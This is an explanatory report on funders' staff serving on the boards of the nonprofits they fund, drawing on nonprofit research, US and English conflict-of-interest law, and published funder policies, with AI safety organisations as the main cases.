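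A total ban on donor influence is hard to apply. Tufts University (2026) says it will not accept gifts with "any intended influence over the University's activities," but it also promises to honor donors' intentions. Anyone who pays for a professorship in a particular field intends to influence what the university does. The Council for Advancement and Support of Education, an association for university fundraisers, has a more workable standard, under which donors may give advice but may not keep control over a gift once the university has accepted it.

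Disclosure matters most for private organizations. Florida State and George Mason are public universities, and requests for their records helped expose the Koch agreements. The disputes at Yale and New America, which are private, came out largely because Gage and Lynn were willing to speak. Researchers at a private AI safety nonprofit may be more reluctant, because their next job or grant could depend on the same funder. Such a nonprofit should therefore publish the terms of a funder's advisory role when the role begins, including who chose the adviser and whether the adviser helps decide on the next grant.

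## What studies of many nonprofits find

Most of the cases described so far are well documented because someone sued, complained or resigned, or because a regulator stepped in. Studies of hundreds of nonprofits also cover uneventful arrangements. The researchers mostly work from tax filings, which list an organization's directors and a foundation's grants, and they rarely see what happens in board meetings.

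### How often funders take seats

The clearest survey figure concerns venture philanthropy, which borrows methods from venture capital and combines money with close involvement. Hehenberger (2012), in *The European Venture Philanthropy Industry 2010/2011*, reports on a questionnaire that went to 65 European funders of this kind in the summer of 2011. Fifty replied, a response rate of 77%. Of these, 44% took a board seat at most of the organizations they backed, 28% did so at a minority, and 28% never did. (A chart in the report's summary gives 28% for the first group too, but this must be a mistake, because the shares would then add up to only 84%.)

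Ordinary foundations probably take seats less often than venture philanthropists, who choose to be closely involved. Some of the venture philanthropists also bought shares in the organizations they backed. Grants made up 72% of their funding, but the survey does not show whether seats came mainly with grants or with investments.

Nearly all the funders in the survey offered help with strategy, including at least 10 of the 14 that never joined a board. About three quarters met in person with the managers of the organizations they backed at least every three months. In a study comparing grantees with and without a funder on their board, both groups would therefore often have heard the funder's opinion on strategy.

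Figures for US foundations are harder to find. Ostrower's *Attitudes and Practices Concerning Effective Philanthropy* (2004) reports on a survey of staffed US foundations that received 1,192 replies, a response rate of 35%. Its executive summary covers topics such as evaluation, communications and staff training, but gives no figure for seats on grantees' boards.

Tax filings offer a rough substitute. *International Grantmaking by American Foundations* (Tremblay-Boire, 2015) examined 112 foundations in Washington State that made grants for international causes in 2011, and 100 of their grantees in the western United States. Fifteen of the grantees shared a trustee or senior employee with at least one of the foundations. This count includes donors who run a family foundation and also sit on a charity's board, so the share with a foundation's employee on the board must be smaller, perhaps much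 smaller.

### Donors on boards, and donors who set conditions

Callen, Klein and Tinkelman found in *Board Composition, Committees, and Organizational Efficiency* (2003) that charities with major donors on their boards tended to score better on measures of efficiency. This fits the theory that donors join boards partly to watch how a charity spends their money. But the researchers warned that the result did not prove that donors caused the efficiency. Donors may prefer to give to well-run charities and then accept an invitation to join the board. The result concerns donors, not foundation employees.

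Donors on boards may not do much monitoring. O'Regan's *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?*, which used data on New York City nonprofits, found some evidence that chief executives push their boards toward fundraising and away from monitoring. A chief executive who recruits a donor to the board might therefore gain a source of money without facing much more scrutiny.

David Yermack's *Donor Governance and Financial Management in Prominent U.S. Art Museums* (2015) uses "donor governance" to mean the conditions that donors attach to their gifts, not seats on the board, though it often comes up in this context. Yermack found that museums with strong donor restrictions spent relatively less on administration and more on programs. They kept 45 cents of each additional donated dollar in their endowments, but almost nothing from other sources of cash. Their performance was steadier,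 but they had less flexibility and lower profit margins.

Yermack suggests that donors may impose restrictions partly because museums have weak boards. If so, these restrictions substitute for good oversight by trustees. That lends some support to Nathan Young's suggestion that a funder with a board seat might attach fewer conditions to its grants. The support is indirect, because a strong board need not include the funder. Yermack's other explanations also include museums' frequent financial distress and the private benefits that managers get from being in control.

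### Shared trustees and winning grants

Most research on board interlocks is about whether they help nonprofits win money. Esparza and Jeon, in *Interlocking Boards of Trustees and Grant Acquisition Among Homeless Service Organizations* (2013), studied 523 nonprofits that help homeless people. They used shared trustees in 1999 and 2003 to predict which organizations would win a grant for the first time in 2006, and concluded that interlocks give nonprofits access to useful information.

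This design is better than comparing ties and grants in the same year because the ties came first, and a first-time grant cannot be a renewal from a funder that already liked the organization. But a nonprofit's capability and ambition may explain both its well-connected trustees in 2003 and its first grant in 2006. These organizations also relied heavily on government and community funding, so the result may not apply to groups that depend on one private foundation.

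*Network Connections and Competitively Awarded Funding* (Faulk, Willems and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to the question of funders on boards. The study covered 402 nonprofits and 68 foundations in one metropolitan area, and examined the nonprofits' board connections with one another and with foundations. Better-connected nonprofits, and those with ties to high-status organizations, were more successful at winning foundation grants. The main weakness is that good connections may reflect a nonprofit's reputation, which would attract grants anyway.

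Other researchers have found weaker or more uneven effects. Rico (2016), in *Web of Ties*, studied government funding and found that board members' relationships had small effects compared with a nonprofit's finances and organization. Ties to other nonprofits mattered only if the nonprofit already had government money. *How you do or whom you know* (2017), a project on nine community foundations in two American cities, reported preliminary evidence that large organizations gain more than small ones from high-status boards. Wang and Elfenbein (2026), in *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, summarize Bloch and colleagues (2020) as finding that nonprofits with interlocking boards tended to be better governed and to receive more donations.

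Tremblay-Boire matched the 100 grantees with 96 nonprofits that worked on similar causes in the same counties but had received nothing from the foundations in her sample. Fifteen of the grantees had a tie to one of the foundations, and none of the 96 other nonprofits did. If ties had nothing to do with grants, the chance that all 15 tied nonprofits would be grantees would be about 1 in 40,000.

Her main statistical model, a logistic regression, estimates how much a tie raises the odds of a grant. Because every tied nonprofit had a grant, the best estimate was infinite. The software returned an enormous coefficient with an even larger margin of error, so the result looked statistically insignificant.

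The nonprofits' size is a more plausible explanation than luck. Tremblay-Boire chose not to match the nonprofits by size, since grants can make an organization bigger. Judging by her averages, the grantees had revenue of about $34 million each and the comparison group about $600,000, although a few very large organizations account for much of the gap. The grantees also had about 12 trustees each, compared with about seven. A large organization with a large board has more chances to share a trustee with a foundation and is also more likely to win grants.

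Among nonprofits that received money, those with more foundation ties did not clearly receive more. The exception was money from community foundations, which only 25 nonprofits had received.

### Securing money or watching it

Scholars have two standard explanations for interlocks between an organization and its source of money. One is that the organization recruits someone from the funder to influence the funder and secure its own income. The other is that the funder wants a seat so it can monitor and direct the organization.

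Jeffrey Pfeffer's 1973 study of hospital boards is a classic source for the first explanation. Hospitals that depended on private donations tended to choose board members who could raise money and had influence in the community, while hospitals with other sources of income gave more weight to administrative skill. This suggests that hospitals chose board members based on what the hospitals needed from outsiders. Some nonprofits still do this. The founder of two educational nonprofits told Wang and Elfenbein that "my main concern in finding board members is fundraising."

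Mark Mizruchi's 1996 review of research on companies, *What Do Interlocks Do?*, covers both explanations. A company that needs credit might invite a banker onto its board, or a bank worried about its loan might insist on a seat. The list of directors would look the same in either case. Mizruchi also considers links that neither organization planned, such as when a person joins several boards for prestige or contacts, or because friends asked.

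The timing and circumstances of a seat could help show whether grantees recruit funders for money or funders take seats to monitor grantees. In the first case, seats should appear when an organization is short of cash or hopes for a first grant. In the second, they should appear with or after a large grant, especially at new or troubled organizations. But one seat can serve both purposes if the charity wants a renewal and the program officer wants to monitor the last grant.

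### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a funder knows of 1,000 nonprofits and particularly admires 100 of them. It is much more likely to fund those 100, and its staff are much more likely to join their boards. Suppose also that having a staff member on a nonprofit's board has no effect on whether the nonprofit gets a grant.

| Nonprofits | With a funder seat | Of these, funded | Without a funder seat | Of these, funded |
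|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admired by the funder | 30 | 24 (80%) | 70 | 56 (80%) |
| Others | 10 | 1 (10%) | 890 | 89 (10%) |
| All | 40 | 25 (63%) | 960 | 145 (15%) |

Overall, organizations with a seat are about four times as likely to receive a grant. Seats make no difference within either group, but a researcher who could not tell which organizations the funder admired might conclude that seats bring in money.

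This is a realistic worry, because the same correlation between board seats and grants could arise in two ways. One family foundation's trustee told Tremblay-Boire, "We would go on a board because we have confidence in that organization," and said that a grant would not necessarily follow from the seat. There, confidence led to both the seat and any grant. But an interviewee at another family foundation said that if a relative was significantly involved in a nonprofit, "we will try to support them significantly," so the seat could lead to the grant.

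Tremblay-Boire also tried to establish whether the tie or the grant came first in five of the 15 cases where a nonprofit had both. The Stewardship Foundation had supported the charity Agros International since at least 2002, and Agros's founder joined the foundation's board only in 2010, so the tie cannot explain the earlier grants. In another case, the foundation that shared a trustee with the charity had given it nothing, and the money came from elsewhere.

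She thought that the tie came first in the other three cases, but the evidence is weak. For one of them, the tax filings for two crucial years are missing. In another, a trustee of the Brookshire-Green Foundation joined the board of Direct Relief International in the 2004 fiscal year. The foundation had given the charity nothing in the previous two years, but gave $1,000 in 2004 and $20,000 in later years. The board seat may have led to the larger grants, or the trustee may have come to admire the charity in 2004 and decided to give it both his time and his foundation's money.

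If seats do bring in grants, the reason may be the funder's better knowledge of the organization, as at Redwood, rather than favoritism. A shared trustee can tell the funder that the staff are excellent, or that they are about to leave. Comparing how the grants turned out could separate the two explanations. Grants to organizations with shared trustees should do at least as well as other grants if the trustees provide good information, and worse if they win money for weak projects.

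A study like this would still only show how a seat affects the funder, not whether the grantee changes its strategy.

### What changes when a new kind of member joins

Wang and Elfenbein come closest to measuring a change in direction, though they studied the appointment of business executives, not funders. Using US tax filings from 2010 to 2021, they identified 5,442 nonprofits that appointed a business executive to their boards after at least two years without one. They matched each with a similar nonprofit that added a director in the same year but never had a business executive on its board, then compared how the two groups changed from two years before the appointment to two years after.

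Nonprofits that appointed an executive raised about 12% more in contributions than the comparison group. The chance that they revised their mission statement rose by 16.5 percentage points, and by a further 2.4 points for each additional executive on the board. Most revisions were small, however, and a computerized measure of meaning found the new statements on average 96% to 97% similar to the old ones. The chance of starting a new program rose by only 1.4 points.

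This is much stronger evidence than a comparison at a single point in time. Each nonprofit serves as its own baseline, and the comparison group also gained a new director, so board turnover cannot explain the difference. Before the appointments, the two groups' trends did not differ systematically.

But matching nonprofits on past finances does not account for their plans. A nonprofit that has decided to expand may recruit an executive to help and rewrite its mission statement as part of the same plan. Contributions jumped in the year of the appointment, which is soon for a new director's advice to have had an effect. The increase could reflect growth already under way or a gift that accompanied the appointment. Wang and Elfenbein acknowledge that the groups may have differed in ways they could not observe.

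The results for mission and programs suggest that one new director rarely transforms what a nonprofit does within two years. A funder's employee might have more effect if the organization depends on the funder's money. But a mission statement is a crude measure of strategy, since a research group could drop half its projects to please a funder and still describe its mission as making AI safe.

Most studies of donors and interlocks have measured things less directly related to strategy, such as grants won, donations, efficiency or the effects of restrictions on gifts. This is largely because tax filings record money in detail but describe programs in only a few sentences. Donors' influence on strategy may be easier to study in art museums, since they have wealthy donors as trustees and anyone can see what they exhibit. *New dataset about museum funding* raises the question of how donors influence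 the works that museums display, and an answer would be more informative than another study of spending ratios.

### How to measure the effect of a seat

A good study would start with funder employees who left grantees' boards for reasons unrelated to the grantee, such as illness, retirement or a move abroad. A funder that withdrew its staff from every board at once would be an even better case to study, because neither the funder nor the grantees would have chosen which organizations lost their representative. Researchers would compare these organizations with similar grantees of other funders whose representatives stayed.

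A study should measure each organization's actual choices, such as which projects it started and closed, how it divided its budget and whom it hired. Raters who did not know when the representative left could judge how well each choice matched the funder's published priorities. Suppose the share of new projects that matched fell from 60% to 48% after the representative left, and from 60% to 56% over the same period at organizations where the representative stayed. The estimated effect of the seat would be the 12-point decline minus the 4-point decline, or eight percentage points.

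The funder's grants would have to stay about the same after the representative left, since a change in money could otherwise explain the result. The estimate might also be too low, because directors and executives the representative helped choose would still be there. If the funder sent a replacement at some organizations, researchers could check whether the effect came from the funder having a seat or from the person who held it.

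Sociologists have applied a similar idea to companies by checking whether two companies that lost a shared director to death or retirement restored the link with someone new. Mizruchi's review describes evidence that they usually did not, which suggests that many of these links depended on the individual rather than on a lasting arrangement between the companies. The AI safety cases leave open whether a funder regards a seat as its own when one of its employees replaces another, and the same test would help answer that.

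An experiment would be even more convincing. Wang and Elfenbein cite a randomized program to strengthen the governance of nonprofit health providers in the Democratic Republic of Congo as evidence that better governance can improve efficiency and social impact. A funder could hardly impose its employees on randomly chosen boards, but if its staff received more invitations from grantees than they could accept, it could choose by lottery among the boards it was equally willing to join.

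Any such study would need roughly 100 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point effect, if the change in the share of matching projects typically varied by about 20 percentage points between organizations. AI safety has far too few boards with funder employees for that. Venture philanthropy might have enough, since the European funders in Hehenberger's survey were backing 929 organizations in 2011.

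## What the law requires of a person with two roles

Researchers have not established how much a funder's seat changes a grantee's plans, but the legal duties of the person in the seat do not depend on it. Suppose Dana, a program officer at a US foundation, recommends a $2.4 million grant to a charity that spends $4 million a year. She is also an unpaid member of the charity's five-person board.

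### Serving the charity in the boardroom

A US nonprofit director's duties come mostly from state law. In New York, the duty of loyalty comes from court decisions because the statute refers only to good faith, according to Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *Nonprofit Governance* (2020). In California, a director must put the corporation's interests before her own and those of any other person or entity, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Duty of Loyalty* explains. A director who works for a funder must therefore put the nonprofit's interests before the funder's.

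A grant agreement that lets the foundation choose a director normally cannot release her from this duty. But directors may consider how their decisions affect the organization that nominated them, as an ethics columnist for Nonprofit Quarterly told a reader.

Dana still has wide discretion under this duty. If the charity wants to start a project that the foundation dislikes, she may warn the board that it could lose the foundation's $2.4 million, because that would hurt the charity. She may not oppose the project just because her employer would prefer something else. Both reasons lead to the same vote, and her colleagues cannot easily tell which one she acted on, so a breach would be very hard to prove.

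Dana also has to compare the charity with its rivals when she advises the foundation. Even if a colleague took over that job, she would have to keep the foundation's preferences out of her decisions as a director.

In California, the duty of loyalty also includes a duty to keep certain information confidential, so Dana may not pass that information to her employer without the charity's consent. The exact scope of this duty is less certain. In *Disclosure of Confidential Information by Directors*, Scovell (2006) asked whether nonprofit directors have such a duty at all and whether they should.

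The board could help by agreeing in writing that Dana may share the accounts and progress reports but not legal advice, complaints from staff or plans to approach other funders. Better still, the foundation could require the charity to report serious problems, such as its cash falling below six months' spending. Dana would then not have to choose between keeping a confidence and warning her employer.

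### When recusal covers almost everything

Suppose the next board meeting has five items: the annual budget, the chief executive's pay, a new research team, the application to renew the foundation's grant, and a plan to find other donors. The foundation has a stake in all of them. It funds 60% of the budget, the new team depends on the renewal, and new donors would make the charity less dependent on the foundation.

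Broad recusal would keep Dana out of the whole meeting, although she would still be legally responsible for overseeing the charity. If she leaves only for the renewal, she will help approve a budget that assumes the charity gets the renewal.

At a charity that gets 5% of its income from the foundation, a foundation employee on the board would remove most of the conflict by leaving the room when the board discusses the grant's renewal. The same recusal rule can therefore work well for a small funder but badly for a dominant one, which also has the strongest reason to want a seat.

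### A foundation director who voted for her other organization

A foundation director may have to vote on a grant to an organization she also helps govern. Lawyers are often asked whether she must abstain, and the question has no clear answer, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Examines Conflict of Interest Issue Relevant to Private Foundations*. The paper discusses *Richard Doermer v. Kathryn Callen, et al* (2017), a decision by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a small family foundation in Indiana.

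The foundation had three directors at the time: Kathryn Callen, her brother Richard Doermer and Phyllis Alberts. Callen was also a trustee of the University of Saint Francis. She and Alberts voted for gifts to the university, and Doermer voted against them. He sued to make the university return at least $115,000 to the foundation and to remove Callen from the board, arguing that her vote was "conflicted" and a kind of self-dealing.

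The trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, and the appeals court agreed. Most of the appeals court's opinion concerns who may sue. Doermer wanted to bring a derivative action, a lawsuit on behalf of the foundation. The court held that in Indiana only a member of a nonprofit could do that, and this foundation had no members, only directors.

The court then rejected the complaint about Callen's vote. Doermer had not cited any case, statute, regulation or foundation rule that made it unlawful. Under Indiana law, a transaction between two nonprofits is not invalid solely because a director who voted for it sits on both boards, provided that it meets one of three conditions:

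- a majority of the disinterested directors authorized it;
- the members entitled to vote approved it; or
- it was fair to the organization at the time.

The two disinterested directors, Doermer and Alberts, had split one to one, and there were no members to approve the gifts. The only remaining test was whether the gifts were fair to the foundation, and the court noted that Doermer had alleged no facts showing that they were unfair.

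Foley & Lardner found the reliance on fairness odd. In a fair deal, each side usually gets something of equal value, but a foundation that makes a gift gets nothing back. Perhaps a gift is fair if it serves the foundation's charitable purpose at a reasonable cost, but the court did not explain how to judge this.

The firm also summarized the case as holding that serving on the grantee's board did not create a conflict, which overstates the ruling. The court held that Doermer had failed to identify a legal wrong, but Callen could still have had a conflict. The court applied Indiana law, and other states may have different rules.

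The decision is some reassurance for Dana's foundation, because her two roles would not by themselves invalidate its grant under a law like Indiana's. It does not cover what she may reveal to her employer or how she should vote on the charity's strategy. Callen was a director on both sides, while Dana is an employee who advises the people making the grant.

The case also shows how few people can enforce a director's duties. If Dana's fellow directors in Indiana suspected her of putting the foundation's interests ahead of the charity's, one of them could ask a court to block a decision, provided no outsider had yet gained rights under it, but could not sue to recover money for the charity. The American Bar Association's 1987 model law would let a director sue on the charity's behalf, which is called a derivative action, but Indiana's lawmakers left that section out. The state attorney general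 has wider powers, including asking a court to remove a director.

Many foundations require recusal even where the law does not, to avoid the appearance of favoritism. Nonprofit Issues' *Foundation Director May Approve Grant To Organization* points out that this can have an unintended effect on a small board. If a foundation has four directors and a grant needs a majority of all of them, it takes three votes, so once one director steps aside, any of the other three can block the grant. If the rules require only a majority of those voting, two votes are enough.

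### Self-dealing and the control test

Federal tax law adds two rules for private foundations, which typically get their money from one person, family or company. The first forbids self-dealing, meaning most payments and other economic benefits to the foundation's "disqualified persons," who include its board members, its substantial contributors and their families. Dana, an ordinary employee, is probably not disqualified, but a program officer who was also a trustee of the foundation would be.

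A shared director does not by itself make a grant self-dealing. The Council on Foundations' *Sharing Board Members With Grantees* quotes a Treasury regulation that permits a foundation's grant to a public charity even if one of the charity's directors is also a manager of the foundation. The goodwill that person gains is an incidental benefit.

The Council advises against earmarking any of a grant for the salary of a foundation trustee who works for the charity. It is less concerned about a university using a grant to pay a professor who is also a foundation trustee, as long as the other trustees know all the facts and the university is free to choose someone else. The self-dealing rule therefore protects well against enriching insiders, but it does little to stop an unpaid director from steering a charity toward her employer's priorities.

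The second rule bears more directly on influence. Under section 4942 of the tax code, a private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year, and a grant to an organization it controls normally does not count toward that amount. The U.S. Treasury's *Federal Regulations* define control as the power of the foundation or its disqualified persons to make the grantee spend money, or to prevent it from spending, by combining their votes or positions of authority.

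Blocking spending can take fewer votes than approving it. If a board has *n* members and needs *q* votes to approve spending, a group that votes together needs *q* votes to approve it on its own but only *n* − *q* + 1 to block it. The table applies to meetings that every member attends.

| Board and voting rule | Votes needed to approve spending | Funder votes that can compel it | Funder votes that can block it |
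|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, simple majority | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Six members, simple majority | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Five members, four must agree | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Five members, all must agree | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Dana's one vote on a board of five gives the foundation no control if decisions need a simple majority. But if the charity's budget needed a unanimous vote, she could block it alone. The definition covers indirect control, so a cautious foundation would count her vote as its own even if she is not a disqualified person. This is a good reason for the Gates Foundation to refuse vetoes as well as majorities on grantees' boards.

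The regulation also covers "positions of authority," so a foundation trustee who is a grantee's treasurer or chief executive, and has the final say over its payments, might control the grantee without a majority on its board.

Financial dependence does not count as control. According to the IRS's *Private foundations*, a foundation does not control a grantee merely by imposing budgetary procedures and requiring reports on how the grantee spends the money. The power to close most of the charity by withholding $2.4 million would not give Dana's foundation control under this test, but the right to veto the charity's ordinary purchases would.

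The rule is not meant to measure influence. It is meant to stop foundations from meeting their payout requirement by moving money between organizations they control instead of spending it on charity.

### What control would cost the foundation

Control does not make a grant illegal, but it can limit whether the foundation may count the grant toward its required annual payout. Suppose Dana's foundation has assets of $200 million and must pay out about $10 million a year. The $2.4 million grant would be almost a quarter of that. If the foundation controlled the charity, the grant would count only if the charity spent all the money by the end of the tax year after the year it received the grant.

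The foundation would also need complete records of the spending, and the charity would have to treat that spending as coming out of its capital, or "out of corpus." The Council on Foundations warns that this can be hard to document because ordinary charities rarely track it.

The deadline could be a serious problem for a research charity. Suppose one that keeps its accounts by calendar year received three years' funding in March 2027. It would have to spend everything by the end of 2028, although it needed some of the money for 2029. If it kept that part in reserve, the foundation could not count it toward its payout and might have to make other grants instead. A foundation can avoid this problem by holding one ordinary seat and no veto, so the tax rules discourage control much more than they discourage board seats.

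### How much AI safety money these rules cover

The self-dealing and payout rules above apply to private foundations. They do not apply in the same way to public charities, companies or donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which donors recommend grants. Public charities have a separate rule against excessive benefits to insiders. The U.S. Treasury calls these insiders "disqualified persons" and defines them as anyone who was in a position to exercise substantial influence over the organization at any time in the previous five years.

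According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the organizations that award the grants it recommends include a public charity, donor-advised funds, a social welfare organization and the Good Ventures Foundation. Good Ventures files its tax returns as a private foundation, so the control test applies to its grants. The test does not apply to a grant from Coefficient's public charity, even if the same employee recommends the grant and sits on the same board.

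There appears to be no public breakdown of how much money goes through each route, so nobody outside Coefficient can say what share of the field's money comes under the private foundation rules. Most of Coefficient's money originally came from Good Ventures, but that does not make all of its grants foundation money.

The control test is also harder to apply to Coefficient because its grant investigators work for a limited liability company that does not make grants. An investigator who sits on a grantee's board is therefore not an employee of the Good Ventures Foundation. But the foundation's donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, are two of the four members of the company's board, so the tax authorities might argue that the donors indirectly controlled the investigator's vote.

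A funder's employee who serves as a director of a grantee owes the grantee the same duty of loyalty whether the money comes from a foundation, a company or a donor-advised fund.

### Independent on Form 990

US charities such as Redwood state how many of their directors are independent on Form 990, their annual public return. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), a director is not independent if the charity or a related organization employs her, if they pay her more than $10,000 as a contractor, or if she or a relative is involved in certain transactions with them. Making a large donation or working for a funder does not by itself disqualify her.

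A funder's employee also fails the test if an unrelated organization pays her for services to the charity and the charity has to report that pay on the form. Dana would probably pass if she served as a volunteer in her own time. If the foundation made the board seat part of her job, as the Gates Foundation does with its sponsored seats, the charity would have to check whether it must report some of her salary.

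The IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* requires charities to use the official definition of independence, even if their own policies define it differently. A charity that considers Dana too close to its funder therefore cannot apply a stricter definition on the form.

Other parts of the form reveal some ties to funders but miss many. A charity must disclose whether anyone other than its board has the right to appoint a director, so a seat guaranteed by a grant agreement should appear, but an informal understanding that the funder can fill the seat probably would not. If Dana and a trustee of her foundation both sat on the charity's board, the charity would have to report their relationship, though it could write only "business relationship" without mentioning the foundation. Two program officers from the same foundation would not have a reportable relationship merely because they were colleagues.

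The form also asks whether the charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy. For this question, the IRS doesn't count competing duties to two organizations as a conflict if the person has no significant financial interest in the matter, so a charity can truthfully answer yes even if its policy doesn't cover conflicts like Dana's. Most charities are also allowed to keep their donors' names private, so a reader looking for a funder's employees on the board will usually need the funder's records as well.

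### Stricter guidance in England and Wales

English charity law starts from the same principle of loyalty as the US rules, but the regulator gives trustees more guidance on managing a conflict. In its guidance on conflicts of interest (CC29), the Charity Commission tells trustees to identify a conflict, declare it, consider removing it, manage it if it remains, and record what they did.

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the Indiana case. A trustee of a small grantmaking charity also sits on the board of a youth charity that has applied for a grant. The Commission treats this as a conflict of loyalty. Even when the risk is low, it says the trustee may stay in the meeting only if they take no part in the decision. If Callen had followed that advice, the gifts to Saint Francis would have had one vote in favor and one against.

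Until April 2026, the Commission accepted that a trustee with a low-risk conflict of loyalty could take part in the decision if the other trustees agreed. *Conflicts of loyalty*, by English barristers at Maitland Chambers, had criticized that advice for ignoring "the single-minded nature" of a trustee's duty.

Other lawyers think the new version is too strict. Withers' *Charity Commission issues updated guidance on conflicts of interest* (2026) calls the ban on participation by conflicted trustees an absolute requirement, and objects that some charities' governing documents allow them to participate. Calling the ban absolute may be an overstatement, because the Commission presents its steps as meant for charities whose own rules are missing or inadequate. But trustees who rely on a more permissive rule risk the Commission considering it inadequate.

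Mills & Reeve's *Conflict, loyalty and proportionality* (2026) takes the view that the guidance has not changed the underlying law. The firm also says that many corporate foundations let an outside body appoint trustees but expect those trustees to use independent judgment. The Commission does not forbid this, but such trustees may have to declare a conflict when a decision involves the body that appointed them.

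If Dana worked for an English foundation and sat on an English charity's board, the decision to accept her employer's grant would create a serious conflict by the Commission's standards, because it involves significant money. Her fellow trustees should consider whether she ought to resign or whether they need more independent members. At a minimum, she should leave the room. The trustees should also consider what she knows. In another example, the Commission calls a conflict high-risk because what a trustee learns at one charity could help the other.

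It is less clear whether the charity's strategy raises the same conflict. The Commission says that a conflict of loyalty can arise when a decision "involves" a connected organization. A strategy that depends on one funder for 60% of the budget arguably involves that funder, but reading the word that broadly would exclude Dana from most of the board's work.

The Commission warns that if trustees don't properly manage a conflict, their decision may be invalid and they may have to cover the charity's losses themselves. It can also intervene as regulator, as it did at Effective Ventures.

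Its most useful advice for a charity considering Dana applies before she joins. Trustees should ask candidates about possible conflicts, and in some cases should not appoint a person who is likely to have frequent or serious ones. A program officer whose recommended grants provide most of the charity's income is an obvious example.

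## Funders' conflict-of-interest rules and how well they work

The law would usually let Dana join the charity's board, so her foundation's rules may matter more. The foundation could bar her from joining, hand responsibility for the grant to a colleague, or just ask her to tell her manager. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's rules matter most because it provides so much of the field's funding.

### From public to private disclosure

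Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy (as Coefficient was then called) published relationships between its grant investigators and the people they funded. It then generally stopped and removed most of the disclosures from its website. In its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it explains that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees, and that it had changed its mind about what was important to share. It kept a few online because people had already discussed them in public or because they helped explain the grant. The disclosure of Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI staff, published five months before the change, is still available.

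Open Philanthropy's investigators still had to disclose relationships internally, and the people who approved grants considered those relationships before deciding. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out grants to people its staff knew, because it thought it would miss some of its best opportunities. That is reasonable in a small field. But after 2017, readers could no longer assume that a grant page without a disclosure meant there was nothing to disclose. Open Philanthropy's staff joined the boards of Effective Ventures and Redwood during this period.

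### Coefficient's current process

Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, anyone who supports the investigator financially, and any other likely source of conflict. Investigators must update it at least once a year.

Coefficient Giving's lawyers review the list, consulting the organization's leaders and sometimes the investigator, and recommend how to handle each conflict. The mildest remedy is to tell the grant's other approvers about the conflict. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, and the strongest is for the investigator to withdraw completely. When an investigation or renewal begins, the investigator must make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the required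 steps. Employees may be faulted for failing to disclose a conflict, but never for disclosing too much.

The choice of remedy depends on how serious the conflict is, how biased or unfair the decision might be or look, and whether another suitable reviewer is available. Taking availability into account is realistic, but it weakens the safeguard when a funder has few experts, as Open Philanthropy did in technical AI safety for part of 2023.

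Coefficient's public summary also leaves open who decides when the conflict involves a chief executive, as Karnofsky's roles at Open Philanthropy and Redwood did.

### When Coefficient began to discourage board seats

Coefficient now generally discourages its staff from serving on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees and potential grantees. It explains that a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with their job at Coefficient. It still allows board service under certain conditions, which it does not list, but encourages staff to consider becoming observers or giving detailed feedback instead.

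An archived copy of Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* from August 2025 has no section on nonprofit boards, but a copy from June 2026 does. Coefficient therefore published this rule between those dates, after Claire Zabel had left the board of Effective Ventures and Karnofsky and Cotra had left Redwood's. The rule may have applied to staff earlier, because the page only summarizes an internal policy.

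The new section fills a gap in the 2025 version, which mentioned boards only in an example about a company that sells services to the funder. Both versions define a conflict of interest as a conflict between a person's private interests and their official responsibilities. That definition fits a grant to a friend, but not an unpaid board seat that an employee took partly because of their work.

Another change in wording may have weakened the policy slightly. In 2025 the lawyers prepared a list that "requires" investigators to take certain steps, but now they "recommend" measures. This may be only an edit, since the new version still refers to required steps.

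### How other funders' rules compare

Some older foundations have published more specific rules, including the Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020), the Mott Foundation's *Conflict of Interest — Trustee Policy* (2017) and the Atlantic Philanthropies' *Conflict of Interest Policy*. Atlantic has since given away its money and closed.

Two funders closer to AI safety have relied on small groups of evaluators, many of whom have other jobs in the field. The Long-Term Future Fund made grants to reduce long-term risks, including those from AI. Oliver Habryka (2020) published a draft of its conflict rules for comment in *Request for Feedback*. The fund has since closed, and its parent organization has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn,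 asks a panel of recommenders to divide up its money. Its row in the table covers one earlier round.

| Funder | Service on a grantee's board | Who approves it | Recusal from the grant | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (2026) | Discouraged but possible | Not stated | Depends on the conflict | Relationships are private by default |
| Hewlett (2020) | Staff need permission | President | Generally required, with looser rules for approved staff seats | No promise to publish conflicts |
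| Mott (2017, trustees only) | Allowed | No approval needed, but trustees must disclose it | Required | No promise to publish conflicts |
| Atlantic (undated) | Barred for staff, with exceptions | Board chair, if no standard exception applies | Required, with an exception for some university research | Conflicts involving approved grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund (2020 draft) | Not covered in the draft | Not stated | Required for partners and close family | Many conflicts that do not lead to recusal |
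| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No general rule described | Panel votes on declared conflicts | Required if the panel finds a conflict | Names of recommenders who agree to it |

Atlantic's rules were the strictest. A staff member who wanted to join a grantee's board usually had to persuade the board chair in writing that the benefits justified the risks. Atlantic worried that staff would feel pressure to "deliver" its money, that grantees would become complacent and that other funders would stay away. It also applied the rule to advisory committees, while the Gates Foundation is much less strict about advisory roles.

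Atlantic exempted its outside trustees from the restriction on board seats, arguing that people were less likely to see them as its agents. This exemption is the weakest part of the policy, because a trustee usually has more power over a foundation's money than a program officer does. Trustees still had to withdraw from decisions about grants to organizations they helped govern.

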